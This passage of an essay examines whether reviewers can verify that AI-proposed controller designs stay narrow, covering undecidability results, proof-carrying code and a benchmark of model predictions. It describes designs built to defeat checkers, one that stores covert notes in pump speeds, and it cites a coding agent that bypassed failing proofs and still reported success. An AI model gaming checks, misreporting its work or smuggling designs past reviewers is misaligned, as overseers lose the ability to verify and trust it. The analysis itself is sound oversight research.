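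Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Their main point is that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, people routinely predict what a specific piece of code will do, and formal verification has even shown that an operating system is correctly implemented. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones they carry out.

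The Cambridge reply is right about the logic. A reviewer can read design A's table in an afternoon and be certain that the design never learns. The reviewer can also automate much of this work with a checker that returns "cannot tell" when it has no proof, or one that errs only by rejecting narrow systems. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always gives a verdict, never passes a general learner and never rejects a narrow system. For example, a checker could reject every design whose code contains a recognizable general learner. It would reject D and D′ because both visibly contain L, but it would do so even when M never stops and they are harmless. It would also miss a learner written in an unfamiliar form.

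According to Pérez-Acle, a compromise of this kind is possible exactly when there is a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Other programs can be on the list or off it. If the gatekeeper must always reach a verdict, the list must be a decidable set. A property company might have to admit only a small set of programs, since it needs a few good cooling controllers rather than every narrow controller that anyone could write.

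The Cambridge reply is less reassuring when an AI writes the designs. The reply is that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and that AI engineers almost never have to worry about whether their programs will halt. That was a fair description of human engineers in 2021, but an AI might not write for human readers at all, and a reviewer cannot assume that it isn't trying to get a design past the checker. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to defeat a checker, and found that the difficulty comes from the adversarial programs and is rare among the random ones. This supports the Cambridge view for code that wasn't written to defeat the checker. But random programs have little in common with designs that a capable AI has optimized, so the simulations don't show how often the problem would come up in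 practice.

One of Pérez-Acle's constructions also applies to general learners. Imagine a checker that passes a design only if it comes with a certificate of narrowness, meaning a proof the checker can verify mechanically, and that never accepts a false certificate. A design could control the plant from a table while searching in the background through every possible certificate for one the checker would accept for this same design. If the search finds one, the design becomes a general learner. Any certificate the checker accepted for this design would therefore be false, so it accepts none. The search never succeeds and the design stays narrow forever, but the checker can never pass it. In Pérez-Acle's version, where the forbidden act is again opening a safe, the program that does this is only slightly longer than the checker's own code. Every checker that never accepts a false certificate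 therefore fails to pass some narrow designs, though someone who only wants a cooling controller has no need for this particular one.

### Time limits

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to a different step. Rice's theorem covers a nontrivial property only if it is semantic, meaning that programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem as if it covered every nontrivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Having exactly n internal states, for instance, is a nontrivial property, but anyone can decide whether a machine has it by counting the states. Before applying the theorem to intelligence, someone has to show that intelligence is a semantic property.

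Fox doubts that Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. Adding useless loops can make any program arbitrarily slow without changing its answers. Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that gives equally good replies but takes a year over each one. People would probably consider it less intelligent. Fox therefore conjectures that any reasonable definition of intelligence includes a time limit, and proves that a nontrivial property with such a limit is never semantic. If it were, every slowed-down version of a qualifying program would also qualify, including those that exceed the limit. If the conjecture is right, Rice's theorem does not apply to intelligence, and whether intelligence is decidable remains an open question. The criticism does not affect the argument about HaltHarm, which uses the halting problem directly rather than Rice's theorem.

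A reviewer's question also depends on more than the function a program computes. The property company cares about designs that can learn a wide range of tasks within a practical time, and a controller that would take 10³⁰ years to learn English is not one of them. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing, memory and time. He calls this a semantic property and uses a Rice-style argument to conclude that no computable procedure can certify it without errors or omissions. But if the budget is part of the definition, two programs that give identical answers can differ in whether they stay within it. Fox's objection then applies, and the conclusion needs another proof.

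For general learners, there is one. Fox points out that a property can fail to be semantic and still be undecidable, and design D′ shows that this is the case here. D′ runs M for only n steps when its log has n entries, so if L is reasonably fast, D′ is too, whether or not M ever stops. A limit on the time per answer therefore fails to exclude it. D′ is a fast general learner exactly when M stops, and a detector for fast general learners would again solve the halting problem. (Fox also proves a theorem that makes some properties undecidable without being semantic. It doesn't help here, because it requires the property to include every program for at least one function, slow twins and all, and a property with a time limit never does.)

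D′ is so hard to judge because its log can grow forever. If the reviewer also limits the data, the difficulty disappears. Suppose the question is whether a program reaches 90 percent accuracy on each of ten named tasks, with 100,000 examples and one hour of computing for each. Running the program for ten hours settles it. The question is decidable for any fixed, finite list of tasks with a fixed time limit.

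Pérez-Acle proves that if the time limit is T steps, any checker that is always right must run for roughly T steps on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished early, the program would have time left to make the prediction false. So in the worst case, checking the code is no faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. A checker can be faster on every program only if it sometimes declines to answer or makes mistakes.

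This is awkward for design C, the transformer meta-trained on 20,000 simulated plants, because running the whole design includes training it. The reviewer could build the controller at full size and test whether it learns the ten tasks, but the review was meant to decide whether to do that. Pérez-Acle's bound comes from programs that consult their own checker, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for design C. It does mean that any shortcut must depend on something specific about the designs under review.

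Real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle, but solving it can still be impractical. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states, so a reviewer could run it for that many steps, by which point it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. But 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters, allow roughly 10³⁰ states, and a machine taking a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to go through them. Pérez-Acle shows that for some programs, the computation that any always-correct checker needs grows exponentially with memory.

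Suppose that a general learner is any program that, after some amount of data, passes a fixed test in each of three held-out domains. If the reviewer limits the time per answer but not the amount of data, tests can confirm that a design is a general learner but not that it is narrow. Pérez-Acle proves that observation can confirm a verdict about behavior only when some finite record of events settles it. A reviewer who keeps adding data will eventually see a general learner pass. No finite record proves that a design is narrow, because the design might still pass after another thousand examples, so showing narrowness requires an argument from the code. Under the stricter definition from Woerner and colleagues, which requires the error to eventually fall below every positive number, no finite record can confirm general learning either.

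### Is it decidable whether rules are learnable?

The proofs so far take a finished general learner and place it after a program that may never stop. Learning theorists have looked for undecidability in learning itself, and their results are the closest published work to a reviewer's question.

Learning theorists usually start from a class of rules, each of which answers "yes" or "no" for every input. For a cooling plant, one such class contains every rule of the form "start the second chiller if the outdoor temperature is above t", with one rule for each value of t. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible way of labeling them "yes" or "no". The threshold rules shatter any single temperature, because some thresholds lie below it and others above. They do not shatter any pair of temperatures, because no threshold rule starts the chiller at the lower temperature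 and leaves it off at the higher one. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. It is 1 for threshold rules and 2 for rules that start the chiller between a and b degrees. If a class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

This number matters because of its link to learning. A class H is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if there is a learner A that, for any error margin ε and any failure rate δ, needs only some fixed number of examples to guarantee

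Prob[error(A(S)) ≤ min_{h∈H} error(h) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

whatever distribution the examples S come from. In words, the learner will almost certainly do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. A central theorem of the field is that, under mild conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proves that no program can decide, for every class that a program can describe, whether its VC dimension is finite. The construction takes any program M, running without input, and defines a class of rules on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each sequence a of zeros and ones that contains only finitely many ones, there is a rule

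h_a(n) = a(n) if M has not stopped within n steps, and 0 otherwise.

If M stops after exactly K steps, the rules can label the numbers from 0 to K − 1 in any way, but they all give 0 from K onward, so the VC dimension is K. If M never stops, the rules can label any finite set of numbers in any way, so the VC dimension is infinite. The class is therefore learnable exactly when M stops. Every rule gives an answer for every number, and Caro points out that this makes the result stronger than a direct application of Rice's theorem, where the difficulty could come from programs that fail to answer. Design D′ uses the same device.

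For any suitable system of mathematical axioms, Caro also constructs a class that is learnable exactly when the axioms are consistent, meaning free of contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the class is learnable, even though it is.

Sterkenburg (2022), in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, asks how undecidable the problem is. Logicians grade such problems by the unbounded searches they involve. "M stops" means that there is a number of steps after which M has stopped, and checking any given number is routine. One search of the form "there is" puts a problem at the level called Σ₁. "The VC dimension is finite" has a longer form:

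There is a number d such that, for all sets of d inputs, some labeling of them matches no rule in the class.

Here a "there is" comes before a "for all", which puts the problem at the Σ₂ level. Sterkenburg also gives a proof, credited to earlier work by Schaefer, that the problem is Σ₂-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of this form. Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question could not decide it. A reviewer with such a device could test d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and would eventually confirm that a learnable class is learnable, but the search would never end for an unlearnable class. Sterkenburg shows that a stricter notion, which requires the learner and the number of examples it needs to be computable, is harder still to decide and is complete for the next level, Σ₃.

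*Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms* (2021) more closely addresses whether training would turn a design into something else. A model underfits when it has too little capacity to capture the patterns in its data. Some training procedures produce models that underfit at first and fit the data well later. The paper proves that no program can decide, for every training procedure, whether the procedure will eventually produce a model that does not underfit. The proof makes the procedure's capacity depend on whether another program halts.

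These results don't show that general learning capacity is undecidable for the designs a reviewer is likely to see. The underfitting result concerns a single dataset, so it has no bearing on how many kinds of task a system can learn. VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is, and an infinite VC dimension means that the class is too flexible for any learner to give the PAC guarantee. Threshold rules are learnable in this sense, but a controller that could learn nothing else would be extremely narrow. Detecting whether a class is learnable is therefore different from detecting whether a system is a general learner.

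Whether the VC dimension is finite is also a trivial question for a network of fixed size. Suppose design C has 10 million weights of 16 bits each and gives yes-or-no answers. There are at most 2^160,000,000 ways to set the weights, and shattering n inputs requires 2ⁿ different rules, so the VC dimension is at most 160 million. The reviewer still can't tell from this bound whether the controller could learn traffic flow or English. Computing the exact VC dimension of a finite class is possible in principle, but Caro cites results implying that it is probably infeasible when the class is given as a compact circuit.

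Sterkenburg's most useful observation for a reviewer may be that learnability is decidable when the classes under consideration are all learnable or all unlearnable. He considers families of classes built from a fixed stock of rules, where each class is specified by a program that lists its rules. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for any notion of learnability, no program can decide whether a given class is learnable if the family contains both learnable and unlearnable classes. But if the stock contains only rules of the form "between a and b", every class in the family has a VC dimension of at most 2. All of them are therefore PAC learnable, and a detector can answer "yes" without reading the program.

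## Restricting designs so that narrowness can be proved

Sterkenburg's detector can answer "yes" without reading the program because every class it is given is learnable. A reviewer can arrange the same thing for narrowness by requiring designs to be written in a form that guarantees it and refusing all others. A tool then only has to check the form, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out because the form is a structural property. The difficulty is finding a form that guarantees narrowness but still allows a useful cooling controller.

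### Four limits that a tool can check

Some limits are easy to check mechanically, and each closes one route to wider learning. A tool can add up the memory a program declares, and the operating system can enforce the total. The tool can also confirm that the weights are stored in a read-only file. It can reject any program that contains an instruction for generating, downloading or launching code, or that accepts any input other than numbers from named sensors.

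| Limit | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of memory | Collecting data without end | Learning whatever fits in the memory |
| No weight updates in use | Retraining on new data | In-context learning |
| No writing or running of new code | Replacing the controller with another program | A network that treats its input as instructions |
| Fixed input format | Direct access to new sources, such as door records | Other data rewritten as sensor readings |

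A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states after reading its data, so it can end up following at most 2^m different prediction rules. With 3 bits there are at most eight rules, and a reviewer could read them all. With one megabyte the bound is 2^8,000,000, which excludes nothing of practical interest.

The ban on new code still lets some networks run new programs, because part of their input can serve as a program. *The hard problem of hard alignment*, a blog post, notes that language models with memory can simulate Turing machines, and Hu and colleagues showed that a transformer with fixed weights can imitate many algorithms if it receives the right input. Similarly, a fixed input format does not confine a network to one kind of data. Goldblum and colleagues got vision networks to learn from advertising-click data by arranging it in the shape of images.

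Design A, the table of rules, satisfies all four limits and is narrow. Design B breaks one because the software refits its regression every Monday. Design C, the meta-trained transformer, satisfies all four if the engineers cap the length of the log it reads. So these limits would rule out a harmless regression and allow the only design of the three that might be a general learner.

More specific rules work better. For design B, the reviewer can let the coefficients change but fix the shape of the formula, so that every refit produces another straight-line formula over the same dozen sensors. For design C, the reviewer can remove the log and give the network only the current readings. With frozen weights and no record of the past, the same readings always produce the same settings, and the controller learns nothing in use. It might still cool well, because it would keep what it learned from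 20,000 simulated plants, but it could no longer adapt to a clogged heat exchanger, which was the reason for wanting design C.

### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) generalize this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They start with a finite set of components that provably have some property and a set of operations that provably preserve it. Engineers can use these operations to assemble the components into an unlimited number of systems, all of which have the property.

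Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. A single layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. A loop can break this guarantee, as when an AI agent keeps calling a language model until the model's output marks the work as done. They restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also add a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default.

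Little of this helps to prove that a design is narrow. A judge could keep the chilled water between 5 and 12 degrees, but it checks one output at a time, and a general learner and a table of rules may well choose the same pump speed on a given day. They differ in how their choices change as data accumulate. Assembling a design from proved components also fails. Design C can learn, even though it consists entirely of transformer operations, such as matrix multiplication, that learn nothing on their own. The method needs operations that keep a design narrow when they are combined, and nobody seems to have a useful list of them.

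Melo and colleagues also claim that if a system is certain to halt, its other nontrivial properties are decidable, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. This is true in the case they work through, a network whose input always has n bits, because a checker can try all 2^n inputs. It is false in general, and the delayed learner D′ is a counterexample. D′ answers from design A's table until the log is long enough for the program M to have stopped, then switches to the general learner L. D′ halts on every input as long as L does, but no program can decide, for every M, whether the switch will ever happen. This counterexample does not come from a published source, though *The hard problem of hard alignment* uses a similar device, a language model that describes each step of a Turing machine in a harmless sentence and calls for violence if the machine halts.

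Limiting the controller's whole working life removes the difficulty. If the company retires the controller after N log entries, the reviewer can run M for N steps and see whether the switch ever happens. The counter that Melo and colleagues propose, which they compare to biological mortality, would set such a limit if it ran over the system's entire life and not just over each answer. But checking a learner by trying every input would still be infeasible. A log of 1,000 entries, each with twelve readings of 16 bits, holds 192,000 bits, so there are 2^192,000 possible logs. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable number of cases, which is enough to cover every possible combination of only five readings.

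They also recommend networks with test-time training, in which some layers train themselves while the network is in use and must settle after a set number of steps. Such a network always halts and is designed to learn.

### Designs that keep changing

Halting is a property of a fixed program. A single-author preprint from June 2026 reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about programs that rewrite themselves. It claims that no algorithm can certify in advance that a safety property will survive a system's next modification, so lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. If this were right, design B could never have a lasting certificate, because it computes a slightly different function every week.

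The proof concerns a property P and an update procedure Φ, which takes a program and returns a modified version. Φ must remove P from at least one program that has it. A program that never answers anything must lack P both before and after the update. If two programs compute the same function, their updated versions must also compute the same function. Now take the set of programs that either have P both before and after the update or lack it both times. Membership in this set is a nontrivial semantic property, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem. The argument is sound up to this point.

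The author then wrongly concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to have P will keep it. The preprint's own example shows the error. In that example, P is the property of answering every input, and Φ turns any program into one that answers at most one input. Every program that has P loses it, so anyone who knows that a program has P can predict the outcome with certainty. The question was undecidable because it was not known whether the program had P to begin with, but a reviewer who has just certified the program does know that.

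The delayed learner does support a weaker result, that no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying design whether it will stay narrow. The controller starts as design A's table, and its nth weekly update runs the program M for n steps and installs the learner L if M has stopped. A reviewer can check whether the controller is narrow in its first week by running M for one step. But it stays narrow forever only if M never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

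Proofs are still possible for some particular designs. Design B starts with a straight-line formula, and if the Monday refit can alter only the coefficients, each refit produces another straight-line formula. By induction, design B has a straight-line formula every week for as long as the building stands, even though it never stops changing. The author grants that the theorem does not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself, so the pessimistic conclusion is about unrestricted self-modification.

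The clause that lets design B swap its formula for any model in a public library would break the induction at the first swap. The reviewer can remove the clause, or require the controller to stop and wait for a new review before each swap. Waiting matters because, as the author points out, a system that runs during the check is acting under a version nobody has certified.

### Proofs supplied with the design

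Fixed forms are crude, since a design may be provably narrow for a reason nobody considered when writing the list. An older idea from computer security lets the designer supply the reason. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, a way for the core of an operating system to run code from untrusted users. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the user submits a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program.

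The check works backward through the program, one instruction at a time, and builds a single logical statement that, if true, guarantees every instruction is safe. For an instruction that writes to memory, it adds the condition that the address is writable at that moment. For a branch, it adds a condition for each path. In one example, a user program receives the address of a two-word table entry. It may read both words, but it may write to the second only if the first is not zero. The user has to prove the finished statement from the rules in the policy. The operating system derives the same statement from the code it received, so a proof about some other program will fail. Someone who tampers with the code or the proof either gets caught or ends up with a program that still obeys the policy.

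Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. The filters then ran without further checks and were faster than filters made safe by other methods. These filters had no loops. A program with loops also needs an invariant for each loop, a statement that remains true on every pass. Necula and Lee regarded generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use of the method.

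This division of labor suits a review of AI-written designs. The proposing system does the difficult search for a proof. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the reviewer has to trust only a simple checking algorithm and the soundness of the policy. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, consisting of a definition of safety and a small program that checks proofs and loads the programs whose proofs pass. Unlike an unproved assurance, a valid proof is equally good whether or not the designer is honest.

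*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a related scheme in which an AI agent attaches a certificate to an action. A verifier can check the certificate without repeating the agent's whole computation or inspecting all its private data. A similar scheme might let a vendor prove a fact about a network while keeping the weights secret.

AI systems can now write proofs of this kind in large numbers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a set of checkers for which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, while a person reviewed only the specifications. The checkers certified all 3,726 logical queries that arose in verifying 20 software packages. Philipp assumes that any agent may cheat, and cites an industrial report of a coding agent that bypassed failing proof steps with an assumption and still reported success.

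The project also found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, the programs that search for answers to logical queries. Even one of the project's own checkers had a serious weakness until it was repaired. A copy with its exit commands swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. A reviewer who wants to rely on a small trusted checker should therefore have people attack it first.

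Philipp also concedes that locking a specification against tampering does not make it correct. People know fairly well what a specification for memory safety should be, but somebody would still have to write one for narrowness.

### What the proof would have to show

The policy would have to name held-out domains, fix how the controller receives data from each one, and set a tolerance for improvement. One possible version requires that, for every held-out task T and every number n of examples,

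E[R_T(A(S))] ≥ C_T − ε.

Here R_T is the risk on task T, the average is over example sets S of size n, C_T is the risk of the best constant answer, and ε is the tolerance. In words, the design does not do noticeably better on the task than a fixed guess, however much data it gets.

Design B can meet this requirement on a simple task. Two switches are each on or off with equal probability, independently of each other, and the answer is 1 if exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. Neither switch alone is correlated with the answer, so the best straight-line formula ignores both and always predicts ½. Its average squared error is ¼, the same as for the best constant. Every refit yields a straight-line formula, so design B can never do better than ¼, however much data it sees. The requirement therefore holds with ε = 0 for every set of coefficients the design could have.

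Narrowness would be harder to prove for other tasks. If someone fed data on the chemistry of wines into the sensor inputs, design B would probably learn something about their prices. The policy therefore needs to specify whether such rewiring counts, perhaps by considering only data that the building's own sensors can deliver.

Narrowness is much harder to prove for design C, because the weights do not exist yet when the reviewer has to decide. A proof could try to show that the design is narrow under every possible setting of the weights, but the construction by Hu and colleagues suggests that this would usually be false, since some settings make even a very small transformer imitate general learning algorithms. A proof covering only the weights that training will produce would require a far more precise theory of training than anyone has.

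Proofs about trained networks are making progress. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) represents a network as a graph of operations without loops in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The graph has one exact mathematical meaning, and running the network and proving things about it both rely on this meaning. One of the paper's methods passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If the outdoor temperature is between 20 and 30 degrees, each operation turns the incoming range into a new one that is certain to contain the true value, so the last range is certain to contain the output. George and colleagues use such methods to check safety limits for control systems and robustness to small changes in the input. The proofs do not cover the routines that run networks on graphics processors, and George and colleagues warn that rounding can invalidate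 guarantees proved for exact numbers.

The same method could in principle certify narrowness. It would treat the whole log as the uncertain input and let every entry range over all its possible values. If the guaranteed range for the pump speed is still tiny, the controller learns almost nothing from its log. But a controller that ignores its log is no more useful than one without a log. The company wants a proof that the log does affect the settings, but only in ways that help with cooling, and a range of pump speeds doesn't show whether an effect helps with cooling.

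### What an architecture cannot compute

One kind of proof does cover every setting of the weights, by showing that an architecture cannot compute certain functions, as with straight-line formulas and the two switches. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues looked for such limits in larger networks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). The hierarchy ranks problems by the kind of memory they need. Telling whether a row of switches has an odd number switched on takes one bit of memory, while reversing a string takes memory that grows with the string's length. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks and tested them on longer inputs than those used in training. Transformers and simple recurrent networks failed on the tasks that need growing memory, while networks with an added stack or memory tape could succeed.

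Later work makes it unwise to treat this as a guarantee and approve transformers that have no added memory. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that write out intermediate results and read them back before answering. A transformer that answers at once can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, however long its input. One that writes intermediate results can solve the odd-or-even problem by writing "odd" or "even" after each switch and looking back only at its last note. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, under certain assumptions, that if the number of intermediate steps may grow as any polynomial in the input's length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

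Design C writes no text, but it could still store notes for itself because its log includes its own past settings. It could run a pump slightly fast to record "odd" and slightly slow to record "even", then read the note back a few minutes later. A tool that looked for text output would miss this. The reviewer could have the pump speeds rounded to four levels, which would limit each pump to two bits per decision.

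Even a limit that nothing can remove may be little evidence of narrowness. The architecture that failed to reverse long strings underlies today's language models, which can learn a great many other things. Proofs of this kind help with architectures as limited as design B's, but help little with more expressive ones.

### The cost in useful designs

Pérez-Acle's construction showed that a checker that never passes a bad design will refuse some good ones. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that people can sometimes see that a refused program is good. The program in their proof runs forever if the checker approves it and halts otherwise, so a checker that never errs cannot approve it. Anyone who trusts the checker can therefore conclude that the program halts. Panigrahy and Sharan prove this for halting and think it extends to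 other properties.

The expensive refusals for a property company are those of ordinary designs. Under the rules a reviewer could enforce today, the company could use design A, design B with a fixed formula, or design C without its log. It could not use a controller that adapts to faults nobody listed, because nobody can yet prove that it would adapt only to faults in cooling plants. For simple jobs the restriction may have no drawback, as with the packet filters, which ran faster because of their proofs.

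In between, the reviewer can accept a design that performs better but is harder to prove narrow. Suppose the engineers want design B's formula to also multiply one sensor reading by another. This would probably predict electricity use better, since the heat that a water loop carries depends on the flow multiplied by the temperature difference. But the answer to the two-switch task is a + b − 2ab, where a and b are 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off. The richer controller could learn this task perfectly, so its error would fall from ¼ to zero and the old certificate would be void. The reviewer would have to find another task that the new formula provably cannot learn, and each further addition to the formula leaves fewer such tasks.

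## Judging a design from its documents

Nobody can yet prove that design C, the meta-trained transformer, will stay narrow, but the reviewer can try to predict from the design how the trained system will behave. Researchers make similar predictions when they choose which experiments to run, and some have a reputation for doing it well. Until recently, nobody had measured how good researchers are at this or whether AI systems are any better.

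### Predicting which training recipe wins

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, put 500 multiple-choice questions to a range of language models. Each question describes a dataset and three training recipes, in words and in code. A recipe specifies the network, the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights), the loss function and the length of training. The language model must predict, without running anything, which recipe will have the lowest error on fresh data. Guessing gets 33 percent right.

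The team generated all the data artificially so that nobody could rely on memories of a famous dataset. Some questions involve fitting a curve such as sin(2πx) − tanh(2 tanh(2x)), while others involve separating two interleaved spirals or predicting the next symbol in a random sequence. To find the right answers, the team trained every recipe ten times from different random starts. To exclude close calls, they kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every run of its two rivals.

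Ten machine-learning researchers also took the test, each answering 50 of the questions. They averaged 51 percent, and the best scored 66 percent.

| Test-taker | All questions | Only the optimizer differs | Only the architecture differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 87% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 86% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 84% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 51% | 49% |
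| Best human | 66% | 75% | 64% |

The best models therefore beat the people overall, but mostly because they are good at comparing optimizers. On the 170 questions where only the architecture differs, GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, is barely distinguishable from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, which is far weaker overall, does better. There is only weak evidence that the best human beats the models on architecture, a result Ren and colleagues emphasize. The 64 percent comes from only 22 questions (about 14 right answers) and is the top score among ten people. Still, it is fairly clear that being strong in general doesn't make a model good at judging architectures.

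Some of the right answers are also lucky guesses. Ren and colleagues varied the number of choices, k, and found that accuracy roughly follows

accuracy(k) ≈ a + (1 − a)/k,

as if the model knew the answer to a share a of the questions and guessed the rest. With three choices, a score of 76 percent gives a = 0.64. If the same formula holds for the architecture questions alone, Claude Opus 5 knows about 42 percent of the answers and GPT-6 Astra about 7 percent.

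Optimizer questions are easier because simple arithmetic often settles them. According to a rule that Claude Opus 5 wrote down while practicing on similar questions, the common optimizer Adam can move each weight a total distance of about ηT in T steps at learning rate η, while Adagrad, another common optimizer, takes shrinking steps that total about 2η√T. With η = 0.001 and T = 1,024, that is about 1.02 for Adam and 0.064 for Adagrad. In such a short run, Adagrad may barely move from its starting point, so Adam probably wins. Ren and colleagues turned this sort of reasoning into a fixed decision procedure that got 78 percent of the questions right, slightly more than any language model, though they developed it on the same benchmark, so the comparison favors it somewhat. A reader can mostly judge from these documents how far training will get in the time allowed, not what the network could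 learn with more time or other data.

Reasoning for longer did not help much. The team gave several models the same 50 questions at different levels of reasoning effort, and accuracy changed by no more than the noise, which is about seven percentage points for 50 questions. The longer answers had more detail but usually ended with the same choice. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt made no consistent difference either. Claude Opus 5 stayed at 70 percent on the questions used for this comparison, while two of the other three models got slightly worse. A list of 20 written rules raised GPT-4o from 53 to 68 percent but gave Claude Opus 5 no lasting improvement, presumably because its training already covered most of them.

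### When the data decide

The result that should worry a reviewer most is that changing only the dataset can change which recipe wins. Ren and colleagues built 52 pairs of questions where this happens, with the same three recipes in both questions of a pair. In a later example, the data are random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Raising one parameter of the data from 0.8 to 1.4 makes the next symbol more predictable, and a different architecture wins.

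When a different recipe wins in each question of a pair, a test-taker who ignores the dataset will give the same answer twice and score at most 50 percent. The four models tested on such pairs scored between 46 and 50 percent and changed their answer in only 6 to 23 percent of the pairs. On pairs where the same recipe wins both times, they scored 81 to 95 percent.

A second set of 25 pairs gave similar results. Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe on both sides of every pair. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, got both sides right in three pairs, compared with about 2.8 expected from random guessing.

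These pairs are rare, since the team had to search for datasets that cleanly reverse the outcome. A reader who looks only at the recipe will often be right. But design C depends so heavily on the simulated plants that the reader would need to notice how they differ.

Applying ArchitectureIQ to a review takes some extrapolation, though, because its questions are all about error on more data of the same kind, not whether learning carries over to a new field. Its networks are also tiny, with layers at most 256 units wide, and they train for at most 2,048 steps. Each question offers three options with one guaranteed winner, while a reviewer gets one design and has to say whether it crosses a threshold. That could be harder than ranking, though it is easy for design A.

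For a closer test, someone could meta-train many small networks on different collections of tasks, measure which ones learn in held-out domains, and ask people and models to predict the results from the documents alone. Until someone does this, 76 percent on small, clear-cut comparisons looks like a generous estimate of how well anyone can judge a design by reading it.

### What readers made of the transformer

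The transformer is a useful historical case because it began as a translation method and its original documents are public. Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and six colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They trained it on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and 36 million pairs of English and French ones. The larger version had 213 million weights and took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors. It set records for both translation tasks.

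In the paper, the team tests the design on one other task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. They trained a smaller transformer on about 40,000 annotated sentences, with hardly any tuning for the task. It beat all but one of the earlier systems in the comparison, including several that specialists had built for this purpose. In the conclusion, the team says it plans to try images, audio and video.

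In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog two months later, Uszkoreit (2017) calls the architecture "particularly well suited for language understanding" but adds that the team had already started applying it to images and video. *Understanding Google's Transformer*, an article in the trade magazine Computer Vision News, notes that Google had released a paper called *One Model to Learn Them All* in the same week, along with software for tasks from translation to image captioning. The inventors correctly expected the architecture to work on other kinds of data, so a column in The Japan Times (2023) is only partly fair in describing them as not realizing the magnitude of their discovery.

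They seem to have been surprised by how much a single trained network could do. In *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, Shazeer said he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by transfer learning, where a company trains one model at great expense and then adapts it cheaply to many kinds of problems. He dated this to BERT, a later language model built on the transformer.

The NIPS page for *Attention is All you Need* (2017) has three outside reviews, none of which mentions any use beyond language. The first reviewer, who had read the code and spent a long time reimplementing the system, predicted a significant effect on language processing "almost instantly". The second asked for clearer definitions and significance tests, and the third summarized the paper as an approach to machine translation. Nobody had asked them to look for wider uses, so this isn't much of a test of their foresight,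 but it does show that experts can study a design closely without discussing how widely it might apply.

One proposed translation system was a network to be trained only on pairs of sentences. If someone had asked whether it would be a general learner, the right answer would probably have been no, because the full design included the training data, and a network trained only on that data would have translated sentences. It would have been a mistake to apply that answer to the architecture alone, because other people soon trained the same kind of network on much more varied data. This is a reason for an approval to cover the whole design, including the data, and to lapse when anyone changes the data or the scale.

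A reviewer today can be suspicious of design C just because they know what transformers can do. If an AI system proposes an architecture that nobody has used before, the reviewer won't have that kind of knowledge, just as the NIPS reviewers in 2017 didn't yet know all that transformers could do.

### A legal test based on computing

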